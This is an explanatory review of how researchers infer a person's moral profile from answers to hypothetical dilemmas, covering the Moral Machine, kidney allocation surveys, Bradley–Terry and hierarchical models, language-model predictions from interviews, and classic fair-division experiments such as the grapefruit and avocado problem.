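# Learning a person's moral profile from hypothetical dilemmas: what the answers measure and how stable they are

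## What is a moral profile, and why learn one from dilemmas?

A moral profile describes how much weight a person gives to each moral consideration, such as equality, need, effort or harm. Psychologists, computer scientists and a few app developers try to infer such profiles from people's answers to short hypothetical dilemmas.

Suppose the dilemma is about a cake that Ana and Ben baked together, with Ana doing three quarters of the work. The respondent, who gets no cake herself, can give each of them half, or give Ana three quarters and Ben a quarter. She picks half each. She might have done so because equality matters more to her than effort, because a quarter seemed too little for Ben, or because people usually divide cake equally. A system that collects such answers might settle on the first explanation and predict that she would also split a lottery win evenly between a friend who paid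 for most of the ticket and a friend who paid for little of it. That prediction may be right, but her one answer is consistent with all three explanations.

An option's *features* are the properties that may count morally. Here, they are how equal the shares are and how closely they follow the work. A *weight* is a number for how strongly a feature inclines this person towards an option. A *pairwise comparison* is a question that makes her choose between two options. A numerical profile is her list of weights, but a profile can also be a looser description in words, such as "cares more about equal shares than about who did the work". To predict an answer, a model adds up the weighted features of each option and turns the difference between the totals into a probability, often with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model.

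One answer rarely shows how much weight a person gives to a single attribute. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone who would save a female doctor rather than a man. The choice may be partly because she is a doctor and partly because she is a woman. Only further questions, with male doctors and with women who are not doctors, can separate the two reasons, so the method needs many dilemmas.

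### From questionnaires to dilemmas

The older way to find out what people value is to ask them directly. In 1992 the psychologist Shalom Schwartz set out ten basic personal values, among them benevolence, conformity and hedonism, and a later version has nineteen. Moral foundations theory began with five concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity). In its questionnaire, people rate how relevant various considerations are to right and wrong and how far they agree with moral statements. In 2023 its developers split fairness into equality and proportionality, which is roughly the distinction in the cake question.

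Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world* and object that some of Schwartz's terms already imply approval. People tend to assume, for example, that benevolence is good. Ratings also let a respondent mark equality and effort as equally important without finding out what she would do when they conflict, whereas a dilemma requires her to choose between them.

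The best-known collection of such dilemmas is the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016. It showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups should die. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The dilemmas came in sessions of thirteen and varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age and sex, and whether they were crossing legally. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones.

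At the end of a session, each visitor got a summary of how much the nine factors had counted in their decisions, compared with the average of other users. This summary was a kind of moral profile, but it was a by-product. Awad and colleagues wanted to know what societies expect of driverless cars, and they analyzed the answers by world, country and demographic group. They also looked at six characteristics, such as age, income and religiosity, of the 492,921 users who filled in a survey about themselves, and found that none shifted any of the nine preferences by as much as 0.1. This result compares the averages of large groups, so it doesn't show that individuals hardly differ, since two women of the same age and faith can still disagree about nearly every crash.

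In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) first asked 100 people to name the patient attributes that a kidney allocation policy morally ought, and ought not, to consider. Age had the most mentions in favour (80), partly because the survey had offered it as an example. Health-related behaviour and general health followed. The researchers then gave each of these three attributes two values (30 or 70 years old; one drink a month or five a day; no other major illness, or skin cancer in remission), which makes eight possible patients. They put all 28 pairs of these patients to each of 289 new respondents. The young, healthy, light-drinking patient won 94.0% of comparisons, and the patient with the opposite traits won 6.4%.

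Freedman and colleagues used these 8,092 answers to estimate a single set of scores for the whole group, and used the scores only to break ties in a simulated kidney exchange. In those simulations, the exact scores mattered little once the order of the eight patients was fixed. They also warn that moral judgments are inconsistent, both between people and within the same person. But each respondent saw each pair only once, so the data cannot show how often someone would change their answer if asked again. Researchers repeated questions in later kidney surveys to measure this.

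The shift from the crowd's preferences to each person's came with *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017). It proposed learning a model of each respondent's preferences, then merging the models to predict how the respondents would vote on a new dilemma. It suggested collecting a few dozen comparisons per person, but the Moral Machine data it used held about 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million people, or roughly 14 each.

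That is little data per person, and other researchers using the same website have mostly avoided modeling individuals. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) judges 13 comparisons per respondent too few for accurate individual models and fits one model per country instead. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) also fits one model per country, each with 24 weights.

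Two results are more encouraging. Kim and colleagues fitted weights to the first eight answers of each Moral Machine respondent and tested them on the remaining five. Their model first assumes that a person resembles the rest of her group, then departs from that assumption as her own answers are added. Its predictions improved as the group grew. Eight answers can therefore help predict a person's other choices, but much of the information comes from other people's answers. In kidney allocation dilemmas, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that a small neural network fitted to 20 answers from one respondent predicted about 82% of that respondent's decisions when indecision was not an option and 76% when it was allowed. Language models improved little or not at all when given the same 20 answers as examples.

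### Who wants a profile of one person

Donati and colleagues want software that acts on a person's behalf to have a moral profile of that person, which they call an "individual soft-ethical profile". Soft ethics, a term from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, covers what a person ought to do beyond what the law requires. The decisions they have in mind are small, such as whether a digital assistant should turn off the ad-blocker on an independent newspaper's site, lower the thermostat to save energy, or offer its owner's earlier appointment to a man in a wheelchair.

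Their profile is a set of rules about what the person tends to do in a given kind of situation, rather than a list of weights. It is built from a questionnaire of thirteen everyday scenes. In one of them, ripe fruit hangs in a private park, the gate is open and nobody is around. The respondent decides whether to take some and then rates four reasons from 1 to 5: consequences for others, consequences for herself, social norms, and personal experience. The software compares her ratings with those the questionnaire's designer gave to the same action in advance. If she takes the fruit and rates the reasons 1, 5, 1, 5 where the designer had 1, 4, 1, 3, the similarity is 0.75, which is the sum of the smaller numbers in each pair (9) divided by the sum of the larger ones (12). With a threshold of 0.7, the answer passes, and the software stores a rule that it can apply to similar situations later.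 An answer that fails adds nothing to the profile, so a respondent with unusual reasons would end up with few rules.

The scheme depends on the assumption that people are consistent across similar scenarios. Donati and colleagues grant that this may be false, and they collected no data. They presume that when a generally helpful person acts selfishly, something interfered with her natural disposition. That may often be right, but it makes the assumption hard to refute, because they can attribute any conduct that contradicts the profile to interference.

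*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different use, giving personal moral advice. iSAGE would be a language model trained on one person's writings, social media posts, answers to ethical questionnaires and conversations about dilemmas. When that person asked what to do, it would tell them which values they tend to put first, judging by their past choices, and what someone with those priorities would probably decide. It would also point out where their behaviour falls short of their values. For example, if Alex cares deeply about her family but has a new job that keeps her travelling, iSAGE would detect from her calendar that she is visiting home less often.

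Giubilini and colleagues acknowledge that this proposal is also untested. It differs from the first in its view of a person's values, because they doubt that people always have "true" values before they decide. They argue that some values form as people choose, and that a self that is fairly stable over the short or medium term changes over longer periods. The consequences of a mistake also differ. A user can reject bad advice from iSAGE, and may learn something from rejecting it, whereas an assistant with a wrong profile has already given the appointment away.

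The Templeton Foundation supports a more ambitious project that combines audio journals and values questionnaires with people's decisions in hundreds of dilemmas. The researchers hope to model a person's "moral compass" in enough detail to predict the person's choices and show how the person arrives at them. They want to use such models to evaluate and steer AI systems.

Moral profiling has also reached the public as a game. DilemmaDash's *What do you really believe?* casts the player as a judge, a nurse or a mayor, takes about two minutes per dilemma, and promises "a profile that gets clearer over time". DilemmaDash says it estimates hidden moral dimensions from patterns across many choices, using a statistical method borrowed from test scoring, but that its goal is to map the public, not to profile individuals. A rival app, Dilemmo, offers a "moral fingerprint" with a notice that it is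 not a psychological assessment. These descriptions are not evidence that profiles get clearer, but the claim can be tested. If it is true, profiles fitted to separate batches of one person's answers should agree more as the batches grow.

### Reliable answers, valid answers

Even if the batches agreed perfectly, the profile could still be wrong. *Reliability* means that a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again, while *validity* means that the answer shows what the researcher takes it to show.

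Despite its size, the Moral Machine provides almost no evidence about reliability. The site drew twelve of the thirteen dilemmas in each session from about 26 million possibilities, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

In the kidney survey, a respondent could give consistent, predictable answers that don't reflect his moral views. Freedman and colleagues numbered their eight patients, and for half of the respondents the patient with the lower number always appeared at the top of the screen. The four young patients had the four lowest numbers. A bored respondent in that half who clicked the top patient all 28 times would seem to always prefer the young, then among patients of the same age the one without cancer, then the lighter drinker. His answers would not contradict each other, he would give them again next week, and a model fitted to some of them would predict the rest almost perfectly.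 But we would learn nothing from them about who he thinks should get a kidney. The researchers reversed the order for the other half of the sample, which balances the effect of position in the group's scores but doesn't correct this respondent's own profile.

Nothing suggests that many people answer like this, and some evidence suggests that respondents weigh the options. Kim and colleagues looked at how long 1,727 American users of the Moral Machine took to decide. Users took longer when their estimated weights gave the two outcomes nearly the same score. Someone clicking by position would have no reason to slow down there. Still, slow answers to hard questions show only that the model captures something about how people decide in the game.

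Economists distinguish *stated preference*, what people say they would choose or value when their answer has no real consequences, from *revealed preference*, what an observer infers from choices that do have them. The literature on dilemmas uses these terms loosely. Awad and colleagues write of preferences "revealed by the Moral Machine", while MIT News described the same players as people who could state their preferences, which is more accurate because the crashes were hypothetical. Donati and colleagues borrow the economists' idea that choices reveal preferences but apply it to questionnaire answers. An answer to a hypothetical dilemma is a stated preference, however carefully someone gives it, and whether it matches her conduct has to be tested.

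### From values to conduct

Predicting a person's behaviour from a moral profile depends on three steps. Her values produce her answers, a model turns those answers into a profile, and the profile predicts what she will do. Any one of these steps can fail even if the other two work.

A respondent's answers may not reflect her values. She can misread the question or give the reply that looks decent. If Giubilini and colleagues are right, she may also have had no settled view until she had to answer.

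Honest and considered answers can still produce a wrong profile. Eighteen people in the first kidney survey said that it ought to matter whether a patient has dependants, but Freedman and colleagues kept only the three most popular attributes. A respondent might care above all about small children losing a parent, but none of the 28 questions mentions children. She may well assume that the 30-year-old is more likely to have them, and choose accordingly. The model would then record a heavy weight on youth and predict her answers in that survey very well, but it would go wrong on a question that described a childless 30-year-old and a 70-year-old raising her grandchildren. Figures like the 82% in *Who Gets the Kidney?* have the same limit, because they measure how well some of a person's answers predict her other answers to questions of the same kind.

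A profile that accurately describes a person's values may not predict what they do. Donati and colleagues describe a kind person who reacts with frustration when overwhelmed and unsupported at work. Giubilini and colleagues describe an environmentalist who would have to fly to see family.

A failed prediction does not show which step was at fault. Suppose the woman who halved the imaginary cake later divides a real one and gives Ana the larger piece. She may have answered "half each" because it sounded nice. She may have meant it, but because she wanted Ben to get enough, and the real Ben had just had lunch. Or she may believe in equality but have favored Ana because Ana was standing next to her. More cake questions would help only if the system had misread her reason.

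## How do answers become a profile?

A profile is a set of weights that the researcher infers from a respondent's choices. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives the probability of each choice for a given set of weights. The researcher uses it to find the weights that would have made the respondent's actual answers most likely.

### One cake, two profiles

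Suppose Ana baked the whole cake this time, and Ben has not eaten all day. Option X gives each of them half, and option Y gives Ben two thirds. The researcher first scores both options on each feature. On equality, X scores 1 and Y scores 0. On need, X scores 0 and Y scores 1, because Y gives the hungry person the larger piece. On effort, an option scores 1 if the baker gets the larger piece, 0.5 if the pieces are equal and 0 if she gets the smaller one, so X scores 0.5 and Y scores 0. The researcher chooses these scales. If effort ran from 0 to 10, its weight would have to be ten times smaller to give the same predictions.

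The researcher then subtracts X's scores from Y's, multiplies each difference by the person's weight on that feature, and adds up the results. The table shows this calculation for two imaginary people. The first cares most about equality and the second about effort.

| Feature | X | Y | Y minus X | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1.0 × −1 = −1.00 | 0.5 × −1 = −0.50 |
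| Need | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.8 × 1 = +0.80 | 0.8 × 1 = +0.80 |
| Effort | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 × −0.5 = −0.25 | 1.5 × −0.5 = −0.75 |
| Total | | | | −0.45 | −0.45 |

The last step turns the total, d, into a probability with the logistic function:

P(Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A total of 0 means the options tie, so each has a probability of 0.5. A total of −0.45 gives Y a probability of 0.39, so either person would choose the half-each option about six times in ten.

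The formula gives a probability because people do not always answer the same dilemma the same way. One way to justify it is to assume that a person makes a small random error in judging each option and then picks the one that seems better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, the result is the logistic function, as Cousins, Keswani and colleagues note in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025). If they follow a normal distribution, the result is an alternative formula, the Thurstone–Mosteller model. Under either formula, answers should vary most when the two options score nearly the same.

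Suppose a real respondent picks half each. Both profiles gave that answer a probability of 0.61, so it doesn't favor either one, and countless other sets of weights would fit equally well. A second question helps only if the profiles assign different probabilities to its answers. If nobody in particular baked the cake but Ben is still hungry, effort drops out of the sum, and the probability of giving Ben two thirds becomes 0.45 for the first person and 0.57 for the second.

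If the respondent now gives Ben the larger piece, the second profile fits her answers slightly better. It gives the pair of answers a probability of 0.61 × 0.57, or 0.35, against 0.27 for the first. It would be more useful to ask about a case where Ana did bake the cake, nobody is hungry, and the choice is between half each and two thirds for Ana. The probability that the respondent gives Ana the larger piece is 0.32 under the first profile and 0.56 under the second, a gap twice as large.

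With fifty answers, a computer multiplies fifty such probabilities and adjusts the weights to make the product as large as possible. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. It can fail when there are few answers or when they all favor the same principle. If the respondent has chosen equal shares every time, a higher weight on equality always makes her answers more likely, so no weight is best. Fitting programs therefore often penalize large weights or start from a guess about the weights people tend to have.

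The overall size of the weights is hard to interpret too. Doubling all of the first person's weights leaves her priorities unchanged but lowers the probability of Y from 0.39 to 0.29. Large weights could mean that she cares a lot about these things or just that she answers consistently. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) fitted this formula to each person's answers about which of two patients should get a kidney. In the first survey, the patients differed in the decades of life they would gain, their child dependants, their drinking and their past crimes. The researchers then rescaled each person's weights so that their squares added up to 1, which keeps the proportions and discards the overall size.

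### People who don't add things up

The formula applies the same weights to every question, but a respondent may care about equality between friends and about need between strangers. A single set of weights would then fall between her priorities in the two settings and describe neither accurately.

It also adds the features up, so how much one feature counts can't depend on the others. One participant in the first of Boerstler and colleagues' surveys apparently decided differently. When Cousins and colleagues reanalyzed their answers, years of life gained seemed to matter only if the patient had no dependants. Going from no dependants to one also mattered much more than going from one to two, but a single weight on the number of dependants makes the two steps equal.

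A strict rule is harder to represent with weights. A man might decide by need first and consider effort only when needs are equal. If Ben is much hungrier than Ana (a difference of 1 on need) and Ana did all the work (a difference of 1 on effort in her favor), any weight on need that exceeds the weight on effort predicts his choice. If Ben is only slightly hungrier, with a difference of 0.1, the weight on need has to be more than ten times the weight on effort, and for a difference of 0.01, more than a hundred times. No fixed pair of weights works for every gap. The weight on effort can't be tiny either, because he always follows effort when needs are equal. A model fitted to a modest number of his answers will probably settle on moderate weights, and then wrongly predict that he would let a lot of effort outweigh a little need.

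Steeply decreasing weights can imitate a strict priority order when each feature takes only a few values. In the first kidney survey, each of the four features had three levels, so weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1 per level reproduce such an order exactly. Those weights are harder to find from limited data. Boerstler and colleagues simulated a respondent who always went by dependants, then drinking, then crimes, then life gained. They fitted a separate model to each session of about 60 answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Logistic models from different sessions agreed on 90.3% of pairs on average, so about a tenth of the predictions changed from session to session even though the respondent's rule stayed the same.

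A decision tree might suit such a person better. It is a flowchart of questions about the features, such as whether one person is hungrier and, if not, whether one did more of the work. A random forest grows many trees on random parts of the data and takes a majority vote of their predictions. Neither model assumes that the features' effects add together. Cousins and colleagues fitted these and other models to the answers of 55 individuals from the two kidney surveys, using 70% of each person's answers for fitting and the rest for testing. The table shows each model's average held-out accuracy, which is the share of the test answers it predicted correctly.

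| Model fitted to each person | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 90% | 78% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% |
| Cousins and colleagues' two-stage model | 90% | 90% |

Logistic regression on the differences between two patients is the Bradley–Terry formula from the cake example, so the gap between the first two rows in the second survey probably comes from how the researchers set up each fit. Trees and forests did worse than the simple additive model in the first survey and no better than logistic regression in the second, perhaps because they need more answers to find the same pattern.

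The two-stage model also adds up the features, but it first transforms each one with a curve learned from the person's answers. The curve can be a step, so that one dependant counts the same as several, and its shape can depend on one other feature. For the participant who seemed to ignore life gained when there were dependants, the two-stage model was only slightly more accurate than the logistic model, at 78% compared with 76%. But the logistic model showed little more than that dependants and drinking mattered most to this person and crimes hardly at all. So a profile can predict a person's answers nearly as well as a better profile and still misdescribe how they decide.

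Nobody knows this participant's true rule, and the two-stage description could be wrong too. Cousins and colleagues therefore also tested the models on simulated respondents that followed rules the researchers had written. One simulated respondent gave a point to the patient who would gain more years, a point to any patient with dependants and a point to any patient who had waited more than six years, with some random error added. The two-stage model recovered both thresholds and was 76% accurate, compared with 74% for logistic regression and 68% for a decision tree.

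### Finding the right features

None of these models can assign a weight to something the researcher left out. One remedy is to train a flexible model alongside the simple one and see where the flexible model predicts better. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) did this with answers from the Moral Machine. The simple model was less accurate than a neural network until the researchers added six features for the type of conflict, such as humans against animals or old against young. Its accuracy then rose to 77.1%, almost level with the network. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) added rule-like features, including a penalty for people crossing illegally, to a model that summed the value of the pedestrians on each side.

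This approach needs far more answers than one person will give, so for an individual it is simpler to ask which features matter to them. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), participants first said in their own words which features of a kidney patient should and should not count, and then commented on a list of further ones. The interviewer picked two features that the participant had called relevant and built a comparison in which each favoured a different patient, so the participant had to weigh one against the other. But people may not know everything that influences their decisions, so their own list could be incomplete too.

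### Ratings in place of choices

Clearer Thinking, which publishes free online tools, asks people for ratings instead of choices. *A Data-Driven Approach To Understanding Your Morality* describes how Over and Greenberg built the profile. They wrote 323 short scenarios in which somebody does something that people might find wrong, and listed 38 principles that could explain why. The language models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 scored how far each action violated each principle, and a human settled the larger disagreements. Then 359 people in the United States each rated about 130 of the scenarios from 0 (not at all immoral) to 5 (extremely immoral).

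Over and Greenberg fitted a linear regression to each participant's ratings. As in the cake example, the model multiplies each feature by the person's weight for it and adds up the results. Here the sum is itself the predicted rating, so the model doesn't need a logistic function. Fitting finds the weights that minimize the total squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. If someone has a large weight on dishonesty, the model predicts that they will give a high rating to a scenario with a lot of dishonesty.

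The researchers then dropped principles that were vague, barely improved accuracy or rarely got a weight above zero. Fifteen remained, including dishonesty, loyalty, impurity, unfairness and harm to the vulnerable. A user of the public tool rates at least 45 scenarios and gets a weight for each of the fifteen. In the study, the median R², the share of the variation in a person's ratings that the model accounts for, was 0.47. The mean was only 0.38, so the model must have fitted some people badly. The tool shows users how well it predicts their own ratings. A poor score could mean that they follow other principles or answer inconsistently.

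A rating contains more information than a choice, because it shows how wrong the person thinks the action is. But the rating also depends on how she uses the scale. About 26% of all ratings in the study were exactly 0 or 5. A sum of weighted features can also exceed 5, so the predicted rating for an action that violates many principles can be higher than the scale allows.

The features are less certain here than in the kidney surveys, where a patient either has two children or does not. If a participant sees nothing dishonest in a white lie that the language models scored as dishonest, her low rating will lower the weight on dishonesty in her profile, even if she hates lying.

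The regression also excludes negative weights. If a principle's weight comes out negative for somebody, the procedure removes that principle and fits the rest again. Over and Greenberg reason that real people may be indifferent to a principle but don't value its opposite. This seems right for causing pain but is less clear for authority, since some people admire disobedience. Their profiles would show only a zero for authority.

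A weight of zero is easy to misread. More than half of the participants had weights above zero on eight or fewer of the fifteen dimensions, and 14% had no weight on dishonesty. In a shorter article, *How To Understand Your Morality, Using Data*, Over and Greenberg (2025) caution that a person with no weight on dishonesty may still care about honesty. The dimensions overlap, so a weight on unfairness or loyalty may account for her disapproval of lies. Physical pain was left off the final list because it improved the predictions for very few people, although most participants presumably object to hurting others.

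Some of the weights nevertheless reflect real disagreements. In one scenario, a car kills a man's dog, and he cooks and eats it. The 45 raters with positive weights on both impurity and social taboos rated this 4.2 on average, and the 15 raters with zero on both rated it 1.5. The comparison may be slightly circular, because a person's rating of this scenario could have helped to set their weights, but one rating among 130 can't explain a gap of that size.

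### Borrowing from other people's answers

Ten or twenty answers leave most of a person's weights uncertain, so a *hierarchical* model also uses other people's answers to help estimate them. Kim and colleagues built an early hierarchical model for the Moral Machine in 2018. It treats a person's weights as a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution around her group's average, and estimates the average, the spread and everyone's individual weights together.

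In the cake example, suppose that three quarters of the respondent's neighbours have the first profile, which favours equality, and a quarter have the second. Before she answers anything, the chance that she has the first profile is 75%. When she divides Ana's cake equally, the chance stays the same, because both profiles made that answer equally likely. When she then gives hungry Ben the larger piece of the cake that nobody in particular baked, the chance falls to 70%. She would have to give many such answers before the model no longer classified her as a typical neighbour.

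This is sensible when there is little data, and it improves predictions for most people. It works against someone with unusual views, because her profile starts out describing her neighbours. The distribution also records which weights tend to go together. For instance, Kim and colleagues expect a culture that values infants highly to value pregnancy too. A respondent who spares infants may therefore get a high weight on pregnancy before she has seen a pregnant character.

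Kim and colleagues also borrowed information between each person's own answers. They broke the Moral Machine's characters down into shared features, so that a choice about a female doctor also affects the prediction for a male one. This predicted held-out answers better than giving each character a separate value. Giving each person their own weights improved the predictions further, so the borrowed information did not account for all of the accuracy.

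*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) takes the same idea much further. It trains a model on 3,956 American and British respondents to the World Values Survey, each of whom answered about 130 questions on subjects such as religion, politics and trust. The model condenses a new person's answers into 32 numbers and uses them to score the text of each possible reply to a question. If there are two possible replies, it uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the difference in scores into a probability. Nobody has to list the features, because the model learns from the wording which replies tend to go together.

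To check whether the 32 numbers describe the person, Xu and colleagues replaced them with somebody else's. On the World Values Survey, accuracy was 8.7 percentage points higher with people's own numbers. This is good evidence of individual differences, although the survey uses statements of opinion rather than dilemmas. However, the numbers have no names, so a user can't learn from them, for example, that equality counts twice as much for her as effort.

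Xu and colleagues also used the numbers to steer a language model, Llama-3-8B, towards the person's likely replies. Steering predicted replies 2.6 points better than putting all of the person's answers in the prompt. On the items that divided respondents most, the two methods were effectively tied, with steering ahead by 0.3 points.

### Language models that read or interview the person

A language model can also predict a person's answers by itself, from the text of the dilemma and some information about her. One way to supply that information is *fine-tuning*, training the model further on her answers. In *When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?* (AAAI conference, 2026), Deng, Wang and colleagues had 200 people each answer 300 everyday yes-or-no dilemmas. They trained BERT, a small, older language model, on the answers of 120 participants, then trained a separate copy for each individual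 on roughly 200 of that person's answers, mixed with some of the group's.

The individual copies correctly predicted 63.4% of the person's other answers, compared with 60.2% for the group model, so training on 200 of the person's answers improved accuracy by about three percentage points. The improvement came from the dilemmas that divided participants most. On easier ones, the individual copies did slightly worse than the group model. A larger language model might learn more from the same answers, but Deng and colleagues fine-tuned only BERT.

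These figures don't show that logistic regression is much the better method, because the tasks differed. In the kidney surveys, where it reached 90% accuracy, each patient was described by four or five numbers, and random pairs often included one patient whom nearly everyone would favour. Deng and colleagues' dilemmas were written in prose, with no ready-made features. Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how well one could guess with no information about the person.

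*SOLAR* (2025) used GPT-4o to predict individual Reddit users' moral verdicts from material retrieved about each of them. Two of these users called other people's conduct unacceptable less than 8% of the time, so a program that always answered "acceptable" would be right about them more than 92% of the time. *SOLAR* therefore reports a score that gives the rare verdict as much weight as the common one.

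In the most careful test of interviewing so far, predictions based on interviews were about as accurate as such baselines. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each. It asked ten open questions that invited personal stories, then three to five follow-up questions based on what the person had said. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas, most with three or four possible answers, and GPT-5 predicted their answers from the transcripts. It scored 40.0% with the full interview and 39.2% with no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer among the other participants scored 40.7%.

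With 46 people, the study could have missed a small benefit, but its confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than about three points. To find the cause, Su and colleagues had a second language model, from a different company, examine 453 wrong predictions. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that would have separated the person's choice from the alternatives. In another check, the second model saw only the transcripts and the questions. It found relevant material for about half of the person–question pairs, but the option that material favoured was the person's choice in only 35% of those pairs, while the majority answer was right in 48%.

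No human checked the audits, though a second auditing model, made by the same company as GPT-5, reached similar conclusions. Those conclusions make sense given what people say in such interviews. A woman may say that family means everything to her and that she hates letting people down. Both remarks are relevant to whether she should miss her sister's birthday to help a colleague, but they don't settle it. The interviews did contain information about personality. With the follow-up questions included, one of GPT-5's two guesses at a participant's Myers–Briggs type was right 54% of the time, up from 33% without them.

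Su and colleagues suggest asking about concrete trade-offs that resemble the decisions to be predicted. They had already partly tried this by asking 26 of the participants four fixed questions, for example about a forced compromise or a rule they had broken, but this did not improve the predictions either. The interviews may not be the only problem. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, language models' predictions improved little even when the models were given a respondent's own choices in the same kind of dilemma.

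De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025), in *Beyond Value Elicitation*, replaced the interview with a role-playing game. Players act as themselves in a realistic story, make decisions and justify them to one another. The researchers record each decision and what influenced it, both inside and outside the game. GPT-4o turns these records into a written moral profile, then uses it to predict how the player will answer new dilemmas on the same subject. Its predictions improved when its instructions linked the player's actions to motives and to knowledge of the subject. De Ninno and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, but it collects decisions along with the reasons for them, which Su and colleagues' interviews mostly lacked. The player can also read and dispute the resulting profile.

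## What do cake-sharing and lottery questions measure?

Several principles can lead to the same division, as with the cake that Ana and Ben baked, so an answer may not show which principle the respondent followed. Her answer may also depend on the explanation given for the difference between the recipients, even when the numbers stay the same.

### One division, several principles

Suppose Ana and Ben win £900 on a lottery ticket. The table shows how five common principles would divide the money in two cases. In the first, they each paid half the ticket price and have the same savings. In the second, Ana paid two thirds and has £400 in savings, while Ben has £100.

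| Principle | What it favours | Same payment, same savings | Ana paid more, Ben is poorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Equal shares | £450 each | £450 each |
| Effort or merit | Shares in proportion to what each person put in | £450 each | Ana £600, Ben £300 |
| Need | More for the person who has less | £450 each | Ana £300, Ben £600 |
| Efficiency | The largest total benefit | £450 each | Ana £300, Ben £600 |
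| Helping the worst off | The best possible position for whoever ends up with least | £450 each | Ana £300, Ben £600 |

The efficiency row assumes that an extra pound does more good for someone who has less. Economists call the principle in the last row *maximin* and associate it with the philosopher John Rawls.

If Ana and Ben paid the same for the ticket and have the same savings, a respondent who gives them £450 each reveals almost nothing about her priorities. If Ben is poorer and she gives him £600, her answer shows that she put something ahead of equal shares and of who paid for the ticket. That could be need, efficiency or helping the worst off, which would all favour Ben because he is poorer and benefits more from each pound. To separate them, a question has to describe someone who is badly off and would also benefit less.

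Even carefully designed problems have such overlaps. Herreiner and Puppe (2007), in *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly*, gave 267 economics and law students in Bonn up to ten problems in which the recipients valued the same goods differently. In the most complex problem, half of the students who saw it chose an allocation worth 52, 48 and 51 units to the three recipients. This allocation has the highest total, is the best available for the worst-off recipient, and gives each recipient a share they wouldn't trade for another person's. Its popularity doesn't show which of these properties the students cared about.

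Another of their problems better isolated the wish to avoid envy. Two allocations were each worth 40, 52 and 52 units to the same three people, but under one, the person with 40 would have preferred someone else's goods. The allocation without envy got 27.8% of the choices, and the other got 12.5%. Since the values were identical, neither efficiency nor concern for the worst off can explain the gap.

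The students could also throw goods away. In a problem with two recipients and three goods, giving each recipient their favourite good produced values of 49 and 48 and left over an item worth 5 to either. Giving that item to the second person would have made the values 49 and 53. Yet 70.4% of the students discarded it, which made one person worse off and nobody better off. They may have disliked the larger gap or wanted to prevent envy, and Herreiner and Puppe say they cannot tell which from their data. If the questionnaire had required the students to hand out everything, it would not have shown that so many would accept waste.

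### The same fruit, for needs and for tastes

The best-known study of such questions, *On dividing justly* (Yaari and Bar-Hillel, 1984), used a problem in which need and efficiency conflict. Participants had to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of vitamin F from a grapefruit and nothing from an avocado. Smith's body gets 50 milligrams from either fruit. Both men want the fruit only for the vitamin, and they cannot trade afterwards.

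Other respondents got a version about taste, in which Jones likes grapefruit enough to pay up to a dollar a pound and detests avocados, while Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. In a third version, the vitamin figures are only what Jones and Smith believe, and nobody knows the true ones. The numbers and the five possible divisions are the same in all three versions.

| Jones gets | Smith gets | Vitamin F (Jones, Smith) | Needs | Tastes | Beliefs |
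|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 600 mg, 600 mg | 8% | 9% | 34% |
| 6 grapefruit | 6 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 600 mg, 900 mg | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 800 mg, 800 mg | 82% | 28% | 51% |
| 9 grapefruit | 3 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 900 mg, 750 mg | 8% | 24% | 4% |
| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | 1,200 mg, 600 mg | 2% | 35% | 7% |

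When the fruit met a need, 82% of 163 respondents chose the division that gave both men the same amount of the vitamin. When it satisfied a taste, only 28% of 122 respondents chose that division, and the most popular choice gave each fruit to whoever would pay more for it.

Each respondent saw only one version, so the researchers did not observe anyone changing their answer. But they assigned the versions arbitrarily, and if the groups were alike, at least 54% of people (82 minus 28) would equalize the benefit for needs and choose something else for tastes. A profile with a single weight on equal benefit would therefore be wrong about more than half of people in one of the two versions.

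Yaari and Bar-Hillel then reduced the amount of the vitamin that Smith got from each fruit. At 20 milligrams, 82% of a new group still equalized the vitamin, although this now meant giving him 8 of the 12 grapefruit. At 9.1 milligrams, equalizing meant leaving Jones with 2 grapefruit, and only 38% chose to do so, though it was still the most popular choice.

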